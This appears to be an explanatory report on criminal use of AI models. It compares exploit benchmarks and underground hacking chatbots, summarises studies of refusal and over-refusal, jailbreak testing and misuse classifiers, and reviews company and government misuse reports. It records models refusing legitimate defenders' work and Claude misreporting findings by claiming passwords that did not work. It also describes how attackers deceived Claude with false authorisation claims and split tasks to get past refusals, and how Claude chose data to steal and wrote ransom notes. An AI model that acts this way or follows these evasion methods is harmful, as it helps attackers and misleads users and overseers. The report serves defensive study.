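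Some tests have become too easy to distinguish the best models. The research group Epoch AI found that near-perfect scores had hidden a substantial difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed up only on newer tests such as ExploitBench. In that test, models try to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) for 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on it, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Astra scored only 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym.

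OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of security capability. OpenAI defines such a model as one that, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a model succeeded on a simulated network with no defenders.

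### Commercial, open-weight and underground models compared

Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout compared the three kinds of model that criminals might use. Its researchers gave each model two short pieces of code and asked it to find the flaw. They then worked with the model to build exploits for two deliberately vulnerable programs, one harder to exploit than the other. The researchers played an opportunistic attacker with some technical knowledge.

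In 2026 Forescout repeated the tasks with eight newer models, this time as agents working on their own. It included no underground models because it couldn't find any convincing candidates. The table shows how many models succeeded. The commercial figures for 2025 are derived from Forescout's overall failure rates for that year, which fit a total of 44 tested models.

| Models | Number tested | Found the first flaw | Built the easier exploit | Built the harder exploit |
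|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, 2025 | 17 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Underground, 2025 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Open-weight, 2025 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial, 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Open-weight, 2026 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

In 2025 the underground products did about as well as the commercial models on every task but the hardest, probably because many of them ran on commercial models. Forescout lists WeaponisedGPT, the best of the underground products, as running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and concludes that attackers might be better off using commercial models directly.

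Three of the products had WormGPT in their names, but each ran on a different model. The one based on GPT-4o found both flaws and built the easier exploit. The Grok version found both flaws but built no working exploit, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo version failed at everything. This fits the idea that the base model matters far more than the brand, although the GPT-3.5 version was also handicapped by having no memory of earlier messages.

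The sellers' software often made the models worse. Telegram limits messages to 4,096 characters, which is too short for much of the material used in exploit development, and some of the websites garbled code. The models also still refused some requests. A bot called DarkGPT declined to help with the easier exploit, and the GPT-4o version of WormGPT once declined to continue with the harder one.

Forescout collected 23 underground products but could fully test only 11. Seven bots appeared abandoned, including some whose sellers had charged up to $300 for "lifetime access". For ethical reasons, the researchers also declined to pay for premium versions, so the comparison may have missed better products. Three sellers agreed to answer one question as a demonstration, but none of the answers persuaded Forescout that the product was worth its price.

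The failure of every open-weight model in 2025 is limited evidence about open-weight models in general, because Forescout used compressed versions, and many were small or out of date. In 2026 it chose much stronger ones and let them act as agents, so the improvement reflects those choices as well as a year of progress. Most of the open-weight models still did badly on real software. Forescout asked the eight models to find a serious flaw in a program for managing guest access to Wi-Fi networks, and four of the five open-weight models reported only false or unexploitable flaws in all five attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 found a real flaw in three of its five attempts.

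### How much of a model's ability reaches a hacking GPT

In the 2026 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex found both flaws in the short pieces of code but refused to build either exploit. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, built both. A hacking GPT based on Kimi would have been more useful to someone who wanted an exploit, regardless of which model was more capable.

Test results for the best commercial models can overstate what a hacking GPT built on them could do. To measure the American models' full ability, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the strongest security abilities of any models it had yet released. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable runs behind additional classifiers. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's advanced security functions for a group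 of testers, so a customer who built a hacking GPT on the ordinary version would not have had them.

A builder who uses an open-weight model gets nearly all of its ability, but these models are less capable than the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. CAISI found that one of these open-weight models, GLM-5.2, would help an agent develop exploits even with the model's safeguards intact.

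A few months is a short delay when models' abilities change this fast. Nearly all the people in the RAND trial failed its harder challenges, which Claude Opus 4.6 and other models later solved. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter security tasks, so it could probably solve at least some of the RAND challenges, though nobody appears to have tested it on them. A hacking GPT based on GLM-5.2 would have to let the model run commands as an agent to offer that ability, because a Telegram bot that only answers questions would leave most of the work to the customer.

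## Tests of what models refuse and what they refuse wrongly

A base model's refusals limit how much of its ability a hacking GPT can use. But a refusal to build an exploit, like GPT-5.3-codex's in Forescout's comparison, would also hinder a penetration tester whose client wanted proof that a flaw was dangerous. Tests of refusals therefore have to count both the harmful requests that a model answers and the legitimate requests that it declines.

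### How developers train and measure refusal

Developers usually start with a written policy. They then collect examples based on it, some from people and some generated artificially, and train the model to refuse what the policy forbids (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*). An agent can also do harm through the commands it runs, so OpenAI has added training in simulated working environments, where its models learn to act safely as well as answer safely.

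A high refusal rate on harmful requests is easy to achieve, since a program that refused everything would score 100%. Models that refuse more harmful requests don't seem to consistently refuse more harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models on general requests, not specifically security ones, and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often they complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. A tester who measures only one of these error rates therefore learns almost nothing about the other. The rate of false refusals ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% across the models.

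Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Some search the answer for phrases like "I can't help", which may also appear in a helpful answer. Others instruct the model to print a fixed marker when it declines. Agents are harder to score because they can do much of the work before refusing. In one test described below, agents left working attack material in their files in 12 of the cases counted as refusals.

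### Ten models and 1,290 security requests

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *CyberDualEval* (November 2026). They collected 430 programs with known security flaws and made three requests about each, in separate conversations. The first asked the model to find and explain a flaw in the source code. The second asked for a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, for example by crashing the program. The third asked for an exploit that achieved something an attacker would want, such as stealing private information.

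Proofs of concept are the hardest requests to classify, because some are harmless demonstrations and others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, giving higher ratings to those that left an attacker less work. Saebo and colleagues counted 587 requests as safe (all the analysis requests and the proofs of concept rated 1 or 2) and 703 as risky (all the exploits and the proofs of concept rated 3 or 4).

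The ratings seem to reflect real risk. A DeepSeek model built working exploits for 26 of 27 flaws when given proofs of concept rated 4, and for 15 without them. But in 17.6% of comparisons between two experts, one rated a proof of concept safe and the other rated it risky, so even a sensible model would sometimes be marked wrong.

The table shows results for six of the ten models and for a crude rule that answers every analysis request and refuses everything else. The score is the sum of the two rates, written as fractions, minus 1. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that always refuses or always answers scores 0.

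| | Safe requests answered | Risky requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | 73.3% | 100% | 0.733 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (open-weight) | Over 98% | Under 2% | About 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Over 99% | Under 1% | About 0 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 0% | 0 |

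No model beat the crude rule. Five of the seven commercial models refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts considered safe. The other two answered some but were poor at telling the safe ones from the risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe ones and 13% of the risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe ones (93.0%) than the risky ones (75.8%).

Users of Opus 5.5 may have fared better than its result suggests. In nearly all its refusals, Anthropic's system switched the conversation to an older model, Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues recorded each switch as a refusal without checking whether Opus 5 would have helped. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse every request for an exploit, since penetration testers write exploits as part of their job.

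Separate filters run by the providers produced 99.5% of the commercial models' refusals, so the test is much better evidence about those filters than about refusals the models learned in training.

The open-weight models almost never refused. They also succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check automatically. Someone building a hacking GPT on one of these models might have few refusals to remove, at least for technical work of this kind. However, the requests weren't openly criminal, and the same models might refuse ones that were.

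None of the ten models came from Google or xAI, so the test can't show how the ten compare with xAI's Grok, which several sellers of hacking chatbots have used.

Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in its security tests of Claude Code, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Refusal of disguised requests

Saebo and colleagues asked plainly for what they wanted, but someone trying to misuse a model may use a jailbreak. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by other language models. With production safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%.

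This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because the attacking models had been told to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar attacks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and published its safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

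A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, refused 87.5% of the same prompts, compared with 79.8% for the larger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including when the request is legitimate, so these figures alone do not show that Luna is safer.

A refusal rate for single prompts also says little about an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed would be

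1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker may learn from each failure, or the model may resist every version of the same trick. OpenAI therefore runs another test in which an attacking model adjusts its approach over several messages, and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

### Defenders whose requests were refused

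In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to help them respond, but the models refused some of the critical work. The staff switched to open-weight models that they ran themselves, according to Saebo and colleagues' paper.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied refusals of this kind using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this American contest, student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers, with everyone's permission. All the students' requests were therefore legitimate, so any refusal was a false refusal.

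The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models.

The refusals were concentrated in some of the most important defensive tasks. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about examining activity logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But the two groups of requests were for different things, so the words themselves may not have caused the whole difference.

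Some of these refusals may not have been refusals. Campbell and colleagues detected them with a program that searched for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. In a check of 200 answers, the program counted half as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. The refusal rates for malware analysis are therefore particularly likely to be too high.

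OpenAI's own figures show how much its safeguards restrict legitimate work on a current model. In a test of defensive tasks, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard safeguards and 92% with the more permissive settings for verified defenders. Since the model was the same, the difference must come almost entirely from the safeguards.

The difference is even larger on another OpenAI test, which covers requests such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. According to The Next Web, GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards completed 1.5% of these requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for authorised security work, completed 95.0%. The special training may explain part of this difference.

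### Whether it helps to state authorisation

In the student competition, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, since attackers often falsely claim authorisation.

The evidence that the statements caused the extra refusals is weaker than these percentages suggest. The published figures imply that only about 130 requests mentioned authorisation and that the models refused about 29 of them. Those requests may also have concerned more sensitive tasks, which could explain both why the models refused and why the students mentioned permission.

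Campbell and colleagues tried to rule this out by having a language model rewrite refused requests without the mention of authorisation. The refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of about 11 requests. But they appear to have resubmitted only requests that the models had refused, so the rate could only fall, and the models might have answered some of those requests on a second attempt without any change. The 50% refusal rate for requests that mentioned both authorisation and an attack-related term is the most striking figure, but it seems to be based on only about ten requests.

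Saebo and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on newer models, adding different introductions to the same requests. One introduction claimed written authorisation for a penetration test. The others described a university assignment, a company's own security team and a test of the model's abilities. They tested these introductions on five models, using 50 of their programs.

Three of the models hardly changed their behaviour. Opus 5.5 became less helpful, answering between 37.0% and 50.7% of safe requests with the introductions explaining the user's purpose, compared with 53.4% without them. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, between 20.8% and 50.6% with the introductions compared with 54.5% without. The introductions were therefore either useless or harmful in four of the five models for which refusal was a real possibility, and DeepSeek refused almost nothing even without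 them.

### What a model can't learn from a request

It isn't clear how a model should respond to a claim of authorisation it can't check. Linder and colleagues argue that a model generally can't infer a user's intent reliably from the request alone. They found that three leading models carried out a set of actions after one introduction but refused the same actions after another. An attacker could therefore benefit from leaving out anything incriminating. In the store audit, for example, a GPT built a data-collection tool once the request no longer mentioned the lack of consent.

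A model that sees only one conversation also can't recognise an attack that someone has split across several. If it refused every request that might be part of an attack, it would have to refuse a lot of ordinary programming requests.

With so little information, models seem to judge requests largely by how closely they resemble harmful ones. Campbell and colleagues trained software to predict which of the students' requests had been refused. Predictions based on a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while those based on attack-related words and claims of authorisation scored only 0.572. The models were evidently doing more than spotting keywords. But a defender's question about an attack is similar in meaning to an attacker's, so understanding the text better wouldn't necessarily help models tell them apart.

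Linder and colleagues propose that developers judge a request by its content instead of trying to guess intent. Developers would consider how much of an attack the answer completes, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise the answer supplies. They would weigh these risks against how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it. For example, instructions for making a program start automatically are routine for Windows computers, but for some network equipment they are rarer, more technical and more useful to an attacker.

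Basing refusals on a request's content would make them more consistent and prevent attackers from gaining anything by telling a better story. But some requests are both very useful to defenders and very dangerous, and for these a content-based policy still has to either refuse defenders or help attackers. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't detect an attack divided into harmless-looking parts. They suggest giving verified users more permissive access.

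### What refusal costs an attacker

Defenders of refusal can accept all of this and reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. A refusal may put off people who are only curious, and it makes determined attackers spend time getting around it. OpenAI expects some widely reusable jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to ensure that they take considerable time and effort to find. Independent testers still find ways past the safeguards of leading models.

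The best evidence that refusals slow people down comes from complaints Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums that jailbreaks are scarce and short-lived. In the RAND trial, refusals were less of an obstacle, usually adding no more than a couple of follow-up messages.

OpenAI's testing suggests that jailbreaking takes more effort now than it did then. Four outside organisations searched for jailbreaks in Astra's full set of safeguards, with more information about what was being blocked than ordinary users get. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and OpenAI then introduced countermeasures. Part of this searching used an estimated 200,000 hours on a powerful AI chip, but OpenAI doesn't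 report how much computing any one jailbreak took to find.

The deterrent effect of refusals is harder to measure, because people who give up leave little trace. It also depends on what people do after a refusal. Someone who asks a commercial chatbot for malware out of curiosity may well stop there, but someone who wants an exploit badly enough to pay for a hacking GPT can use an open-weight model that rarely refuses. Commercial models' refusals hinder that person only to the extent that those models are better than open-weight ones, and AISI put the gap at a few months of progress.

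### Misuse classifiers as a second layer

Misuse classifiers can stop a harmful answer even when the model's own refusals fail. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests when the classifiers were off, but every version with full production safeguards refused them all (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI corrected the model's own behaviour after SecureBio reported the problem.

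Because malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more legitimate requests than malicious ones. If a provider receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
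| Legitimate | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The classifier labels 98% of all requests correctly, but only 95 of the 2,093 requests it flags, or 4.5%, are malicious. There are 999 legitimate requests for every malicious one, so a small error rate among the legitimate requests produces far more flags than the malicious requests do. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests.

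These numbers are invented, but real classifiers evidently flag many harmless requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. Anthropic set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to be cautious and acknowledged that they sometimes caught benign requests. Its early data showed no intervention in more than 95% of sessions, according to SOCRadar. Even if classifiers intervened in only 2% or 3% of sessions, most of the users affected were probably not criminals.

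Most of the 1,998 false flags in the example would affect people who work with code or computer security, because a request to improve a recipe will almost never trigger a security classifier. For a penetration tester, the false flag rate might be many times higher than 2%.

### Blocking, review and the options between them

If the provider in the example blocks every flagged request, it stops 95 malicious requests and turns away 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 for each malicious one it stops. That may be acceptable if answering a malicious request could cause a disaster, but it is much harder to justify when the request is for a phishing email that a criminal could write without help.

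The provider could instead send flagged requests to human reviewers. At five minutes each, they would need about 174 hours to review the 2,093 flags, and a large provider receives far more than 100,000 requests. The user may also have the exploit before anyone reads the conversation, so review is better suited to deciding what to do about an account than to stopping a particular answer.

A second classifier can reduce false flags. Suppose a slower, more careful one checks the 2,093 flagged requests, catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones. It would flag about 86 malicious requests and 100 legitimate ones, so nearly half its flags would be correct. But about 14 of the original 100 malicious requests would get through, instead of five. This is the reasoning behind two-stage systems like the one OpenAI uses for Astra.

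Providers can also make a false flag less disruptive for the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 can pass a flagged request to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notify the user. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users of its programming agent, describes a similar arrangement in which GPT-5.3-Codex hands suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2. A legitimate user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and an attacker loses access to the strongest model.

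Another way to reduce false flags is to narrow what the classifier looks for. Anthropic designed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as those on Fable 5, except that they now let users search for vulnerabilities. Defenders routinely need to do this, but attackers can also benefit.

Flags become more informative when a provider counts them by account. With the invented classifier's error rates, a legitimate user who sent 50 requests would get one false flag on average. A wrapper sold as a hacking GPT might send a much higher share of malicious requests. If 30% were malicious, the classifier would flag about 15 of every 50 requests, and about 95% of those flags would be correct. The provider could tolerate an occasional flag and investigate accounts that collect many. But a penetration tester's account might also collect many flags, so the reviewer would still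 need to know who was using it.

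## Reports of misuse by AI companies and governments

When reviewers at an AI company investigate a suspicious account, they can see what its user asked for over days or weeks and how the model responded. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on some of these investigations. Most of the attackers they describe used Claude or ChatGPT directly, sometimes through stolen accounts, and found their own ways around refusals without needing a hacking GPT.

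### An extortion campaign against 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and then threatened to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

Claude Code surveyed networks, collected passwords and helped the criminal break in. The criminal also let it decide which data to take. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

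Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation, built a classifier to detect this kind of activity, and passed technical details to the authorities. Its announcement doesn't explain how it found the criminal, what Claude refused to do, or whether anyone paid. The case therefore shows that someone got past Claude's refusals, but not how much effort that took.

The same announcement describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to others for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person couldn't have made essential parts of the software work without Claude. It based that judgement on the conversations, since nobody saw the seller try without help. Still, the case is evidence that AI can be useful to unskilled attackers too. Hughes and colleagues had found hardly any beginners on criminal forums who built working tools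 with a chatbot, but one who succeeds can supply many others.

### Espionage with little human labour

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign that involved even less human work. Anthropic says it detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

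The attackers wrote software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

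Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid taking part in attacks, so the operators falsely told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Each small job also looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic doesn't list the requests that Claude refused or report how many attempts the deception took. The group's persistence eventually exposed the operation, which at its busiest sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any person could type. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying organisations that the group had attacked. Monitoring caught an operation that had got past Claude's refusals, but not in time to prevent every break-in.

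### Doubts about the espionage report

The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured tactical work. If it counted commands, the share would be high for almost any automated attack. Network scanners, which attackers have used for decades, perform thousands of actions for each decision the user makes.

It would be more useful to know what the group could have done without Claude. Anthropic says attackers with the right setup can now use AI to do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. That is plausible, but a state-sponsored group may already have had such a team. If so, Claude saved it labour and perhaps let it attack more organisations at once, but did not give it a new ability.

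Claude was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This part of the account is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

Some security researchers criticised the report when it came out because they couldn't check it. Security companies usually publish technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, so that others can search their own records for the same attacker. Anthropic included none in its report and didn't explain why it attributed the campaign to China. It also had a commercial interest in the subject, and ended the report by encouraging security teams to use AI for defence. Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the campaign's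 scale and for how much Claude contributed, though none of this suggests that the campaign didn't happen.

### OpenAI's "gray zone"

A month before the espionage report, OpenAI published a less dramatic account of attackers who used its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from the models. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that total includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking.

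OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes three groups involved in hacking. Russian-speaking criminals used several accounts to write and debug malware. A group working in Korean drafted phishing emails and developed software for controlling infected computers. A Chinese-language group wrote phishing emails in several languages and worked on its malware. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities.

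ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, such as direct requests for an exploit or a keylogger. The Russian-speaking criminals instead asked for components, which OpenAI thinks they assembled elsewhere. OpenAI says many such requests fall into a "gray zone", meaning they could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its examples are translating text, modifying code and creating a website.

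OpenAI therefore relies on account monitoring, which can also draw on information from outside the conversation. In at least one case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which the wording of their requests could not have revealed.

Some of the components are hard to regard as innocent. For example, the Russian-speaking criminals obtained working code for extracting passwords saved in a browser. Even if OpenAI's models refused clearly malicious requests, as the company states, they may still have given criminals a lot of useful help.

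OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the attackers anything they couldn't have got from public sources. The models may still have helped them work faster. OpenAI couldn't see what the groups did outside ChatGPT, so it couldn't measure how much time they saved or how many victims they reached.

The two companies' findings differ partly because the attackers used different kinds of products. OpenAI's models didn't run any of the Russian-speaking criminals' tools, whereas the espionage group let Claude Code carry out attacks by itself. Models also made much more difference in experiments when they could act as agents than when they only answered questions.

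### Whether reports from 2026 agree

OpenAI's 2026 reports provide little evidence about whether hackers still use its models mainly to speed up old methods. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, cover scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence operations. The summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), repeats the company's general point that people who misuse AI usually combine it with older tools, and adds that they may use several models. But the older tools it mentions include websites and social media accounts.

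OpenAI's later reports that year, including *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* from June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) from August and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* from October, are also about influence operations. Hackers may still have been using ChatGPT, even though these reports include no hacking cases. In a plan for improving cybersecurity, OpenAI says that attackers are using AI to improve phishing, speed up malware development and increase the scale of their operations, and that they don't need the most advanced models to do real harm.

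Google Threat Intelligence Group held a similar view in its February 2026 report, which exposed Xanthorox's use of Gemini. It described attackers becoming more productive at research, phishing and malware development, but it had not seen government-backed groups achieve a breakthrough.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, the attackers had Claude carry out or coordinate the attack instead of just answering questions. The company says that methods it saw in the 2025 espionage campaign have since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that does much of the same coordination.

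In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations connected with European politics and gained internal access to at least 14. The espionage group of 2025 broke into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, though those were probably better defended. Another group, whose members included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search for software flaws around the clock.

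Even so, none of the operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and software that its owners hadn't updated, much as they would have without AI. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. But some of the attackers in Anthropic's report did find new flaws, for which no software update yet existed. The students' group found several in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. The activist used an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to break into at least four sites.

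Anthropic cautions that the cases it reports are among the most notable it found and are not typical. It has no comparison group, so its statements about uplift are informed estimates. More automation does not necessarily mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of accounts and gives a better idea of what attackers usually want from Claude. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, comparing each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

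| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Interfering with security software or other defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare their tools. Far fewer used it to move around inside a victim's network, as the espionage group did. But attackers had misused Claude Code on 80% of the accounts, so they were often using an agent even for preparation.

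Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so a change in which accounts Anthropic investigated closely could have affected the result.

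The score measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether its attacks would succeed. An account can score highly even with no sign of a victim, so the rise from 33% to 56% doesn't show that successful attacks became more common. Anthropic would need to follow up with possible victims to find that out.

### Stolen and resold access

A company that builds software on a commercial model receives an API key, a string of characters that identifies its account. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the company's expense. People often expose keys by accident, for instance by leaving them in code they publish online, and criminals run automated searches for exposed keys.

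Anthropic points out that a thief can resell a stolen key, use computing that someone else pays for, and act under the owner's name. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Members of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. In these cases, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic itself.

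Stolen keys also make it harder to decide when to ban an account. A provider that sees a burst of attacks from a respectable software company has to consider whether the company is testing its own systems, an employee is misusing its account, or somebody has stolen its key. If the key was stolen, suspending the account cuts off an innocent customer.

Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group of resellers that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' messages to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. A hacking GPT built on access from such a reseller might not run on the model its operator had paid for, which is another reason to distrust the advertising for these products.

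### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

The best-known legal case over resold AI access involved sexual images, not hacking. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members of the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, created tools for getting past the safeguards on AI services. Others supplied the tools and stolen access, often at several price levels, to customers who used them to produce the images.

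The group collected login details that Microsoft's customers had exposed online. These gave it access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to other businesses. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated "thousands of harmful images", including intimate images of celebrities who hadn't consented. Of the seven customers of the group that it describes, four had allegedly made such images, while the other three had used the stolen access but didn't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. These are Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

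The Storm-2139 case is evidence that people can steal access to a commercial model, weaken its safeguards and sell the result. Someone could run a hacking GPT the same way, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention any help with hacking, so the case isn't evidence that Storm-2139's customers used the models to attack computer systems.

The lawsuit allowed Microsoft to seize a website essential to the group's business, which it could not have done by banning accounts. Some members then blamed each other, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Microsoft presents this reaction as a sign that legal action deters such groups. The lawsuit may have deterred these people, but their reaction doesn't show that the trade as a whole declined. By 2026 Anthropic was describing several groups that stole or resold access, and Trellix had found buyers offering money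 for stolen Claude sessions.

### The British government's account

Government agencies see attacks from the victims' side, including attacks that involve models no company monitors. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations prevent and respond to cyberattacks, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

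The NCSC described attackers using software frameworks that let AI agents carry out attacks. Developers originally made many of these frameworks for authorised security testing. The NCSC said attackers could run them at little cost by combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Both options let attackers avoid a provider's account controls.

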